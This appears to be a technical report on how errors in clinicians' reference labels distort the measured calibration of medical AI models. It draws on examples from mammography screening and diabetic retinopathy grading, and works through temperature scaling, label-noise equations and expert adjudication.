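# Calibrating medical models when reference labels come from less accurate experts

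## Calibration, deferral and where medical labels come from

A diagnostic model takes a patient's data, such as a mammogram or a photograph of the retina, and estimates the probability that the patient has a particular condition. A radiologist may examine a scan scored at 60% more closely than one scored at 5%, and a screening programme may let the model clear the lowest-scoring scans without a radiologist. Both uses depend on the scores being calibrated, so that about 60% of patients scored at 60% have the condition. Developers check this by comparing the scores with labels. In medicine, these labels mostly come from clinicians, who make mistakes. Once a model makes fewer mistakes than the people who labelled its test cases, the comparison becomes hard to interpret.

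### Scores and frequencies

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% turn out positive. Calibration is a property of groups of cases, since any one patient either has the condition or does not. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration by the model's confidence in whichever answer it picks, so that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Under this definition, a scan with a 3% score for cancer is a "no" with 97% confidence.

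Suppose a model scores 1,000 scans and, to keep the arithmetic easy, only ever gives one of three scores.

| Model's probability | Scans | Scans with the condition | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 150 | 25% | 15 points |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0 points |
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 15 points |

This model is overconfident at both ends. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, with each row weighted by its share of the cases. Here it is 0.6 × 15 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 15 = 12 percentage points. Real scores rarely repeat exactly, so practitioners group similar scores into bins and compare each bin's average score with its frequency of positives.

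A low ECE can hide large calibration errors. Hanada and Futami (2026) point out in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. An average over all cases can also hide a large gap in the few that matter most. Even a perfectly calibrated model may not be useful. In the table, 400 of the 1,000 patients have the condition, so a model that gave every scan a 40% probability would have an ECE of zero but couldn't distinguish patients who have the condition from those who don't.

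Developers can often repair a miscalibrated model without retraining it. Recalibration adjusts a finished model's probabilities using a further set of labelled cases. The most popular method, temperature scaling, uses a single number, the temperature T. For a yes/no question, it raises the odds to the power 1/T. With T = 2, this means taking the square root of the odds, so a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 3 to 1, or 75%. A score of 10% becomes 25%, and 50% stays the same. This makes the invented model above perfectly calibrated, but only because its numbers were chosen to work out this way; a real model would usually keep some error. Temperatures above 1 make predictions less confident, and temperatures below 1 make them more confident.

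Temperature scaling never switches a prediction between yes and no, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that it is the only method among linear scalers that never changes a model's answers. They trace the idea to a test of calibration that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958. Medical researchers still widely use variants of Cox's test. The modern popularity of temperature scaling dates from work by Guo and colleagues, who found expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 4 to 10% in most of the neural networks they tried. In one image classifier, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

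Temperature scaling chooses the temperature that makes the recorded labels most probable, so the labels are its only evidence on whether the model's confidence was justified. Mattei and Loureiro show that in the extreme case where the model's answer matches every label in the recalibration set, the best-fitting temperature drops to zero and the model becomes certain of every prediction. Wrong labels also distort the fit, and *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that temperature scaling on noisy medical labels can leave a model worse calibrated than before.

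### Handing the case to a clinician

Guo and colleagues already had a medical use in mind: when a diagnostic network's confidence is low, control should pass to a doctor. The deferral threshold is the level of confidence or risk at which a model stops deciding alone and passes the case on. Breast screening gives the clearest example, because three things can happen to a mammogram. The model can clear it, it can recall the woman for further tests, or it can leave the decision to radiologists. A programme might clear everything below 1%, recall everything above 50% and send the rest to a person. (Those two figures are only for illustration.)

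The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a deferral system by Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands. Their model gave each mammogram a probability of malignancy and a separate estimate of how uncertain that probability was because, as Verboom explained, neural networks tend to be overconfident and the probability alone is not always a good guide. When the model was confident, a low probability meant a normal result and a high one meant recall. All other examinations went to two radiologists, as is standard in the Dutch programme. The researchers set the thresholds on half of 41,469 past examinations and tested them on the other half, where the model decided 38% of examinations alone. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000, compared with 23.9 under ordinary double reading, and the cancer detection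 rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7.

Other designs automate only the clearing of low-risk cases. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) reports on a prospective study, published in March 2026, in which radiologists never saw the roughly two-thirds of mammograms that the model rated low-risk. According to the abstract on cancer.fr (2026), detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000, and recalls rose by 14.8%.

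A threshold, like a temperature, is set from data and can become outdated. In the British study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 cases from each screening centre only to choose the local recall threshold. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography model silently alongside normal screening at two London services, with a threshold based on images from 2016. The model would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks the team changed the threshold, and the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI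 automation*, observe that it is still unclear how best to choose a threshold for clearing scans without a human reading them.

### Truth, reference standard and reference label

Every observed frequency so far has taken for granted that somebody knows which patients have the condition. Three separate things hide in that assumption.

In this report, "truth" means whether the patient has the condition, regardless of what anyone recorded. The reference standard is the procedure whose result a study treats as the right answer, such as a panel's reading or a biopsy. In *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) define it as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. They reserve "gold standard" for a reference standard that makes no errors. The reference label is the answer the procedure gives for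 one case. Machine-learning papers often call this label "ground truth". Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, prefer "reference standard" because annotators' habits and subjective judgement affect their work, so its results can't be treated as absolute truth.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) discusses a study from early in the pandemic that measured how well chest CT detects COVID-19, with a single PCR test as the reference standard. PCR can miss an infection in its early stages. If a patient with an early infection has a negative PCR and visible disease on the CT, the patient is infected but the reference label is "not infected", so the scan is counted as a false positive. The study reported a specificity of 25% for CT, meaning that only a quarter of the people with a negative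 PCR had a clear scan, and acknowledged that the true figure could be higher.

Changing the reference standard can change a study's conclusion even when the data stay the same. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) looked at non-experts labelling medical images with help from an AI system. The help appeared to improve their answers when the researchers scored them against the dataset's original labels, but the effect was small and not statistically significant when they scored the same answers against an independent consensus of radiologists. This is why Bossuyt and colleagues ask researchers to explain why they chose their reference standard and to describe it in enough detail for others to repeat it. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, by Sounderajah and colleagues (2025), extends the checklist to AI studies.

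### Where the labels come from

The common reference standards differ in how far they stand from an expert looking at the same image that the model sees.

The most readily available reference label is one reader's opinion, often from routine care. Radiologists write a free-text report for each scan, and researchers often use that report as the reference standard. For large sets of scans, they extract the labels with software, recently with large language models. These labels can be wrong because the radiologist misread the scan or because the software misread the report, and *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation* (2025) warns that extraction errors carry over into the evaluation.

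A majority vote among several readers removes mistakes that only one of them makes, but not mistakes that most of them share, such as missing a tumour too faint for any of them to notice. Hanada and Futami caution that neither a vote nor a larger test set necessarily removes the resulting bias.

Adjudication replaces the vote with a discussion. The German screening programme, which *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes, does this as a matter of routine. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If at least one of them finds it suspicious, both meet with a head radiologist, and they recall the woman if the suspicion survives the meeting. A cancer that both readers overlook never reaches the meeting. (A single consensus label, by vote or by discussion, is what many datasets offer as their right answer.)

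Experts can label cases using a better instrument than the one being tested. Pavlou and colleagues cite a study that checked "virtual" cystoscopy, a reconstruction of the bladder from CT images, against conventional cystoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bladder with a camera. They also cite one that checked Doppler ultrasound of the leg veins against venography, an X-ray of the veins after a dye injection. Nothing in the second study indicated that the people reading the venograms were unaware of the ultrasound results, and if they knew them, their readings were not an independent check.

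For a biopsy, a pathologist examines tissue rather than the image, so a shadow that misled every radiologist need not make the label wrong. However, the needle can miss the tumour, and the pathologist can also err. Doctors also biopsy only patients whose findings already look suspicious. This introduces verification bias, the distortion that arises when only selected patients receive the test that settles the diagnosis.

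Follow-up, which means recording what later happens to the patient, is the source of labels farthest from expert opinion. In the part of their study that used past mammograms, Kelly and colleagues used 39 months of follow-up, slightly longer than the three years between British screening rounds, so they could count cancers found at the next round as well as interval cancers, which come to light between rounds.

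Drukker and colleagues describe a similar hierarchy, from cheap and widely available standards to costly and more accurate ones, and advise developers to use the highest level they can that also tracks patient outcomes. However, a label's independence from expert judgment is only a rough guide to its quality, since a careful panel may well produce more accurate labels than a follow-up that stops after six months.

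### What makes an expert less accurate than a model

Here, an expert is less accurate than a model if the expert's labels are wrong more often than the model's answers, judged against the truth rather than other experts' labels. Kelly and colleagues come as close to this comparison as a large study can. Of 115,973 women, 2,001 had a cancer diagnosis by the end of the follow-up. The first human reader had flagged 43.7% of those 2,001 women, and the model flagged 54.1%. Some of the later cancers may not have existed on the day of the scan, so both percentages may understate performance, but the reader and the model were assessed on the same women.

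Among women without cancer, the first reader did better than the model, correctly passing 95.2% compared with 94.3%. Overall, the model found about 200 more cancers but raised about 1,000 more false alarms, so the reader made fewer errors in total. "Less accurate" therefore needs two numbers. Hanada and Futami use *a* for the chance that a truly negative case gets a positive label and *b* for the chance that a truly positive case does. For the first reader, *a* was about 0.05 and *b* about 0.44. Using this reader's decisions as labels would mean training and testing on data that record more than half of the eventual cancer cases as healthy.

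The results change when other experts' judgments serve as the reference. Kelly and colleagues repeated the analysis counting only the 876 cancers that the screening round itself had detected, as many studies do, and the same model's sensitivity, the share of cancers it flags, rose from 54.1% to 91.3%. This relabelled the other 1,125 cancers as healthy, so the model's misses among them counted as correct answers and the roughly 280 it had caught counted as false alarms.

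The Dutch study has a single case of the opposite. The first radiologist scored a 52-year-old woman's mammogram as normal, the second scored it as suspicious, and after arbitration she was recalled and found to have an early, non-invasive cancer. The model would have cleared her confidently enough that no radiologist would have read the mammogram. That clearance counts as correct if the label is the first reader's opinion, but the final diagnosis makes it the only cancer found at screening that the hybrid scheme would have missed because of the model.

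*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) notes that the standard measures of accuracy assume that expert labels are correct. Calibration does too, so a claim that a model is calibrated should specify what it is calibrated to. One view is that when the model gives a probability of 80%, a panel of experts should call 80% of such cases positive. A second view is that experts often disagree for good reason, so the probability should match the share of experts who would say yes. A third view is that there is a true answer behind the imperfect labels, so developers should estimate how often each expert errs and calibrate to the truth that the labels imply. A fourth view is that developers should calibrate to biopsies, better tests and later patient outcomes, and rely on expert readings of the image as little as possible.

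## How errors in the labels limit measured calibration

The four views differ on what a model's confidence should match. If confidence should match the truth and the labels are imperfect, a short calculation shows how label errors affect a calibration test.

### From true frequency to labelled frequency

Take all the cases that a model gives the same score, and let *m* be the share of them that truly have the condition. An expert labels these cases. As before, *a* is the chance of a positive label for a truly negative case, and *b* for a truly positive one. Truly positive cases make up a share *m* of the group, so they contribute *bm* to the frequency of positive labels. Truly negative cases make up the remaining 1 − *m* and contribute *a*(1 − *m*). Adding the two gives

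labelled frequency = *bm* + *a*(1 − *m*) = *a* + (*b* − *a*)*m*.

Epidemiologists know this equation from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on surveys that use an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it the same way for disease prevalence in a whole population. Hanada and Futami apply it to calibration separately for each score.

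The equation describes a straight line that runs from *a*, when nobody in the group has the condition, to *b*, when everybody does. The frequency of positive labels therefore stays between *a* and *b*, apart from chance fluctuations in small groups. Even if every patient in a group is ill, the expert misses some of them, so no model can raise this frequency above *b*.

Suppose that *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.90, so the expert wrongly calls 5% of healthy patients positive and misses 10% of the ill ones. The labelled frequency is then 0.05 + 0.85*m*. These rates are invented, and some real ones are worse. The first human reader in the study by Kelly and colleagues had a *b* of about 0.44, so the labelled frequency with that reader's labels would not exceed about 44%.

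### A perfectly calibrated model, tested on these labels

A hypothetical model scores 10,000 scans at 99% and another 10,000 at 1%, and both scores are exactly right.

| Model's score | Scans | Scans with the condition | Positive labels | Labelled frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 8,910 + 5 = 8,915 | 89.15% | 9.85 points |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 90 + 495 = 585 | 5.85% | 4.85 points |

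In the column of positive labels, the first number counts ill patients and the second counts healthy ones. The ECE against the labels is the average of the two gaps, 7.35 percentage points, while the ECE against the truth is zero. As *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* points out, label errors change only the observed frequency, not the model's confidence, so the expert's mistakes account for all 7.35 points.

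That figure would not look odd to a developer, because it is typical of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested, and the model appears overconfident at both ends, as those networks usually do. But most of the model's apparent mistakes are actually the expert's. Of the 1,085 scans in the 99% group with a negative label, 990 show patients who are ill, and of the 585 scans in the 1% group with a positive label, 495 show patients who are healthy.

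### What recalibration does

A developer would naturally recalibrate a model that appears overconfident. If they replace each score with the frequency of positive labels in its group, 99% becomes 89.15% and 1% becomes 5.85%. The ECE against the labels drops to zero, but the ECE against the truth rises from zero to 7.35%. The model is now underconfident, and patients with a 1% risk receive a score almost six times their true risk.

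Temperature scaling harms calibration in a similar way. In this symmetrical example, the best fit sets the model's confidence equal to its average agreement with the labels. The model predicts yes in the 99% group, where 89.15% of labels agree, and no in the 1% group, where 94.15% agree, so the average is 91.65%. A temperature of about 1.92 changes 99% to 91.65% and 1% to 8.35%. Measured against the labels, the ECE improves from 7.35% to 2.5%, but the true ECE again rises from zero to 7.35%.

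Hanada and Futami found that recalibrating real predictors to simulated annotators' answers made calibration worse. They simulated the annotators by randomly flipping some of the labels in four tabular datasets, then fitted a temperature to the average of the annotators' answers. The ECE against the original labels rose on every dataset, from between 6.4% and 10.7% to between 12.2% and 19.1% after recalibration.

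The ECE can hide a shift from overconfidence to underconfidence, because it ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports a classifier whose average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy when the labels were clean. With 10% of the labels corrupted, its confidence was 4.6 points below its accuracy, but the ECE only fell from 7.0% to 6.4%. With 40% corrupted, confidence was 24.3 points below accuracy. Each noise level was run only once, and the wrong labels were used both to train the classifier and to choose its temperature, so the experiment doesn't show how much each use contributed.

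In theory, training alone moves a flexible network's probabilities towards the labelled frequencies, because these best predict the training labels under cross-entropy, the usual loss function. In *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, Olmin and Lindsten (2021) prove that when label errors are equally likely in both directions, the most probable answer for each case stays the same, but the probabilities become less certain on average and are no longer calibrated to the truth. In a small demonstration, they flipped training labels with probability 0.2. Accuracy on clean test data was 98.4%, compared with 99.2% for a network trained on clean labels, but the predictions were clearly less certain. Accuracy, the usual check for whether bad labels have harmed training, would have missed this problem.

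(When the two kinds of error are not equally likely, a few answers do change. With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.90, the labelled frequency reaches 50% only when the true frequency is 52.9%.)

Olmin and Lindsten show that loss functions designed to resist label noise don't guarantee calibration either. With mean absolute error, for example, label noise doesn't change the ideal model's classifications, but its probabilities are useless because it gives every case a 0 or 1, whichever is nearer the true probability. A patient with a 60% risk would get a predicted risk of 100%.

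### Why the distortion grows as models improve

The gap that label errors create is the labelled frequency minus the true frequency *m*, which in the running example is 0.05 − 0.15*m*. The gap is zero when a third of the group has the condition. The labelled frequency is too high below that point, by up to 5 percentage points at *m* = 0, and too low above it, by up to 10 points at *m* = 1.

A calibrated model that is poor at separating ill patients from healthy ones gives scores near the middle of the range, where the gap is small. As a calibrated model gets better at separating them, its scores move towards 0 and 1. The table compares five models that are perfectly calibrated to the truth. Half of the patients have the condition, and each model uses only two scores, a low one for half of the patients and a high one for the other half.

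| Model's two scores | True accuracy | Agreement with labels | ECE against labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 60% | 58.5% | 2.5% |
| 20% and 80% | 80% | 75.5% | 4.5% |
| 10% and 90% | 90% | 84% | 6% |
| 1% and 99% | 99% | 91.65% | 7.35% |
| 0% and 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5% |

The model that is never wrong has the worst ECE of the five. The labels are right in 92.5% of cases, so a model with higher accuracy than that makes fewer errors than the expert. The equation has no jump at that point, and label errors already distort the ECE of weaker models. But above it, most disagreements between the model and the labels are the expert's errors, because exactly one of the two is wrong whenever they give different answers to a yes/no question. A developer who keeps improving the model and testing it on the same labels will see the measured calibration get worse.

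Label errors also limit measured accuracy, as they did on MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether language models can compute clinical scores from a patient's notes. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) recomputed many of the benchmark's labels and checked a sample against answers worked out by physicians. Models that were at the frontier in February 2026 scored meaningfully lower against the original labels than against the corrected ones.

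### The price in cases when the error rates are known

If someone knows *a* and *b*, the equation runs backwards:

*m* = (labelled frequency − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

The correction turns a labelled frequency of 89.15% into (0.8915 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 99%, and one of 5.85% into 1%. With unlimited cases, it removes the distortion. When cases are limited, the labelled frequency is uncertain, and dividing by *b* − *a*, here 0.85, enlarges that uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as *q*(1 − *q*) / [*n*(*b* − *a*)²] for a group of *n* cases with labelled frequency *q*. When *a* and *b* are nearly equal, the labels carry almost no information about the truth and the variance is very large.

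How much label errors matter depends on what the developer wants to know. Suppose the developer wants to know whether 95% or 99% of a group of patients truly have the disease, meaning that either one in 20 or one in 100 is healthy. The number of cases needed in each group to tell two such groups apart with a given reliability is proportional to the sum of their variances divided by the square of the difference between their frequencies.

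With clean labels, the variances are 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, which add up to 0.0574. The difference is 0.04, so the ratio is 0.0574 / 0.04² = 35.9.

With the expert's labels, the labelled frequencies in the two groups are 85.75% and 89.15%. The variances are 0.8575 × 0.1425 = 0.1222 and 0.8915 × 0.1085 = 0.0967, which add up to 0.2189. The difference between the frequencies has shrunk to 0.034, and the ratio is 0.2189 / 0.034² = 189.4.

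The comparison needs about 5.3 times as many cases (189.4 / 35.9). An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 1,490 cases in each group instead of about 280. Correcting the frequencies first doesn't change this, because the correction multiplies the difference and its random error by the same factor.

Most of the increase in the number of cases needed comes from the variances. The smaller difference alone would multiply that number by only 1.4. But in a group where 99% of patients are ill, the true labels vary very little, so the expert's errors account for most of the variance. Telling 50% from 54% takes 1.4 times as many cases as with clean labels, while telling 99% from 99.9% takes about 24 times as many. The better the model, the more of its cases fall in the range where label errors greatly increase the number needed.

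Label errors limit clinical trials in the same way when software extracts the outcome from patients' records. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* examines a trial of 2,512 patients that measured whether doctors had discussed the goals of care with them. With perfect outcome data, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 percentage points between its two arms. As the software's errors increased, the smallest detectable difference grew more than proportionally, though it stayed below 10 points even when sensitivity and specificity were both 80%. Errors of this size are tolerable in a trial designed to detect a large effect, but they matter more when testing calibration near 0 or 1, where the effect to be detected is small.

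All this assumes that *a* and *b* are exactly right. Suppose the developer believes that *a* is 0.04 when it is 0.05. The low-risk group's labelled frequency of 5.85% then converts to a true frequency of 2.2%. This is more than double the correct 1%, but it is a possible frequency, so the developer can't tell from it that *a* is wrong. If the developer believes that *a* is 0.06, the answer is −0.2%, which is impossible. Edwards and colleagues point out that impossible answers are useful because they rule out the assumed error rates.

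Error rates usually come from a validation study, which compares the labels with a better reference standard on a smaller set of cases. The size of the validation study can matter more than the size of the main study. In a survey in East Africa used as an example by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's estimated errors lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. By their variance formula, about four-fifths of the variance came from the estimate of specificity, which was based on 32 uninfected people in the validation study. Enlarging the survey alone could not have reduced the standard error below about 3.3 points.

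### When nobody knows the error rates

In the worked example, a developer who sees only the model's scores and the labels finds that 89.15% of the 99% group and 5.85% of the 1% group have positive labels. The model could be perfectly calibrated, with labels from an expert who has *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.90. The same results would also appear if the expert never erred and the model were overconfident, with a true ECE of 7.35%. Both explanations predict the same proportion of positive labels at each score, so adding more scans to the example's 20,000 would not help the developer tell which is correct.

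There are many explanations in between. If the error rates are the same in both groups, and ill patients are more likely than healthy ones to get positive labels, the true frequency could be anywhere from 88.5% to 100% in the 99% group and from 0% to 6.6% in the 1% group. More cases would make the estimates of the labelled frequencies more precise, but these ranges would remain.

Hanada and Futami prove the general result for a single annotator with unknown error rates. In their example, a model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the labelled frequency at score *z* is 0.35 + 0.3*z*. An annotator with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8 would produce those labels if the true frequency were 0.25 + 0.5*z*, giving the model an ECE of 12.5%. An annotator with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9 would produce the same labels if the true frequency were 0.3125 + 0.375*z*, giving an ECE of 15.6%. It is impossible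 to tell from the scores and labels alone which ECE is correct.

A developer who knows the labels' error rates can measure calibration more precisely by collecting more labels of the same kind. If the error rates are unknown, more of these labels are not enough, and the developer also needs information about the errors, such as a validation study or, under further assumptions, several experts' separate labels for the same cases.

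Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests face the same problem when their reference test is imperfect. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) reports a range for a test's true sensitivity and specificity instead of a single figure. The range is the narrowest that the data and standard assumptions allow. It can include values better than the reference test's own, and it can exclude the "apparent" sensitivity and specificity, which researchers calculate by treating the reference as correct.

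### Easy cases and hard cases

So far we have assumed that the expert is equally likely to miss an obvious tumour and a faint one. Hanada and Futami explicitly assume that, once the truth of a case is fixed, the chance of a label error doesn't depend on the model's score. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* makes a similar assumption. The straight line, the single floor and ceiling, the 7.4% figure, the factor of 5.3 and the correction with one pair of rates all depend on this assumption.

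Real experts probably make more errors on hard cases. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) show that the central equation still holds when *a* and *b* vary from case to case. Among cases with the same score, *a* becomes the average over the truly negative cases and *b* the average over the truly positive ones. Each score then has its own floor and ceiling, so the straight line can become a curve.

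Label errors could distort a good model's measured calibration less or more than the expert's average error rate suggests, depending on whether the model and the expert find the same cases hard. If any expert would recognise the cases that the model scores at 99%, so that *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.99 for them, the labelled frequency is 98%, only one point below the score. But a model that has become more accurate than its labellers must be right about some cases that they get wrong. If it correctly gives 99% to a group of cases whose tumours are so faint that experts miss 40% of them, the labelled frequency is about 59%, and the score looks overconfident by 40 points. Whether the model and the expert find the same cases hard also affects whether labels can show that the model has become more accurate than the expert.

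Menon and colleagues simulated an annotator who finds borderline cases hard. Every case in their artificial dataset had a definite answer, so the true probability of "yes" was always 0 or 1. The annotator's chance of error was close to one half at the boundary between the two classes and fell with distance from it. The fraction of cases labelled "yes" therefore rose smoothly across the boundary, as if the cases themselves were uncertain. The researchers estimated this fraction from 5,000 noisy labels and classified a case as "yes" when the estimate was above one half. These classifications were right 99.46% of the time on clean test data, but the estimates would have been badly underconfident near the boundary if used as probabilities.

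Varying error rates can also change the ranking of cases by risk, which constant rates preserve as long as *b* is larger than *a*. Suppose 90% of the patients in one group have a form of the condition that is hard to see, with *b* at 0.50, while 60% of those in another group have an obvious form, with *b* at 0.95. If *a* is 0.05 in both groups, the labelled frequencies are 45.5% and 59%. A model fitted to these labels would rank the higher-risk group below the lower-risk one, and no recalibration that preserves the order of the scores could correct this. Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking is preserved if errors become steadily more common towards the borderline and a further condition limits how the error rates for positive and negative cases can differ.

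Thresholds are even more sensitive to label errors. If errors are equally likely in either direction for a given case, and always less likely than a correct label, then a true probability above one half always means a labelled probability above one half. Menon and colleagues show that this holds for no other threshold. For example, a true risk of 1% corresponds to a labelled risk of 3% for cases that the expert mislabels 2% of the time, but 20.6% for cases mislabelled 20% of the time. Anyone who wants to clear scans below a true risk of 1% would therefore need to know the error rate for each case. The same problem arises when choosing deferral thresholds.

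Olmin and Lindsten's results hold when error rates vary from case to case, provided that errors are equally likely in both directions. Label error can be mistaken for model error whether or not the rates are constant, since letting them vary only adds explanations that fit the same labels. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, study the least restricted setting, in which the error rate depends on both the case and its true answer. They prove that, however many noisy labels there are, no method can guarantee an error below a level proportional to the average rate of label errors. They conclude that learning from such labels is impossible without some clean samples or strong assumptions about the data.

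## First view: calibrate to expert consensus

On this view, a developer gathers several experts' readings of each case, turns them into one consensus label and calibrates the model to that.

### The case for consensus

The view is most persuasive when a grading scale defines the condition. The best-studied example is diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to blood vessels in the retina. Eye doctors commonly grade it in five steps: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. An eye has moderate retinopathy if it shows the signs that the scale lists under "moderate", and only a trained reader can apply the scale. If several specialists study a photograph, discuss every spot and agree on "moderate", no blood test can prove them wrong. For a condition like this, a careful consensus comes close to defining the diagnosis.

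For other diseases the argument is more practical. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues point out in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (2013) that most conditions have no single error-free test. Only selected patients get biopsies, pathologists can misread them, and follow-up can take years. But a panel can label every image in a dataset, including those of healthy people, and clinicians already trust consensus enough to act on it.

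Consensus also removes many individual errors. The invented expert from the earlier calculations wrongly calls 5% of healthy patients positive and misses 10% of ill ones. If three such experts vote and their errors are independent given each patient's true condition, the majority wrongly calls only 0.7% of healthy patients positive and misses only 2.8% of ill ones. The perfectly calibrated model that scored half its scans at 99% and half at 1% had an ECE of 7.35% against one expert's labels, but its ECE is 1.7% against the majority's. If all three experts make their errors on the same cases, however, voting removes none of them.

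### Voting and discussing

Majority voting and adjudication both start with experts reading each case alone. In adjudication, they then discuss the cases on which they differ until they all agree. (Some studies let one senior reader settle disagreements instead, which makes the label that person's opinion in every disputed case.)

Voting does not take the specialists' reasons into account. Suppose one of three specialists spots a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that is an early sign of retinopathy, and the other two overlook it. The eye is labeled healthy by majority vote, whereas in a discussion the specialist who saw the bulge could point it out to the others.

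### What adjudication changed in diabetic retinopathy

In 2016, Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google published an early deep-learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy in photographs. They took the majority decision of their graders as the right answer, without adjudicating disagreements. Earlier studies had found that retinopathy graders often disagree, with kappa scores of 0.40 to 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

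In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) measured how many cases a majority vote misses. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs alone and then adjudicated their disagreements. Judged against the adjudicated grades, each specialist alone caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the images with moderate or worse disease, while their majority vote caught 88.1%. The individual specialists and the majority vote each wrongly flagged 1% or less of the other images.

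If the adjudicated grades are the truth, the majority labels have an *a* of 0.006 and a *b* of 0.881. Suppose a developer uses the majority labels to test a model that is perfectly calibrated to the adjudicated grades. If the vote misses the same share of cases at every score, no more than about 88% of the model's highest-scoring cases will have positive labels, and the model will look overconfident by up to 12 percentage points.

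The team also compared the adjudicated grades with the majority vote of three other ophthalmologists and traced the cause of each of the 193 differences. Missed microaneurysms caused 36% of them, and 20% came from artifacts that resembled disease, such as dust on the lens. Another 16% came from confusing microaneurysms with small bleeds, a distinction that can decide whether an eye counts as mild or moderate. During adjudication, the retina specialists found that the scale's written definitions did not settle some cases, so they agreed on more precise ones. Afterwards they said they had been more precise than doctors usually are in everyday practice.

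The type of label also affected how much a model appeared to improve. Krause and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. For mild or worse disease, giving the network sharper images raised the AUC by only about 1% against the majority labels, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades. This is probably because sharper images help most with tiny lesions, which a majority vote tends to miss, so finding them did little to raise the AUC against the majority labels.

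Adjudicating all of the roughly 1.6 million training images would have been too expensive, so Krause and colleagues adjudicated 3,737 other images, equal to 0.22% of the training set, and used them only to choose settings such as the image resolution. Against adjudicated grades, the finished model had an AUC of 0.986 for moderate or worse disease, compared with 0.942 for the 2016 design. They conclude that a small adjudicated set allows substantial improvements. However, they also added training images, changed the network's architecture and averaged ten networks, and ran no experiment to isolate the effect of the adjudicated images.

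The result is still encouraging for calibration, because temperature scaling fits only one number and needs far fewer labels than training does. A developer who can't afford to adjudicate the training set may be able to adjudicate a recalibration set. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the study doesn't show whether the model was calibrated to either kind of label.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared an algorithm with the ophthalmologists, nurses and technicians who grade photographs for Thailand's national screening programme, using 25,326 of the programme's images. An international panel of retina specialists adjudicated the reference grades. The algorithm caught 96.8% of images with moderate or worse disease, and the local graders caught 73.4%. Specificity was 95.6% for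 the algorithm and 98.0% for the graders. The algorithm was more sensitive than the graders at every level of confidence, but its specificity was much lower than theirs when its highest score for an image was below 0.7.

The panel mostly adjudicated images on which the algorithm and the local grader disagreed, and the main analysis behind these figures accepted their shared answer on the rest. To test this, the panel checked a random 5% of the images on which the two agreed, and upheld the shared answer on moderate or worse disease 96.2% of the time. When the researchers extrapolated the remaining errors to the unchecked images, the algorithm's sensitivity fell from 96.8% to 86.2% and the graders' from 73.4% to 61.1%. The main analysis had counted shared misses as correct answers. Most people in a screening programme don't have the disease, so even rare misses among the images that both called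 healthy add up to many patients.

### What regulators and reporting guidelines accept

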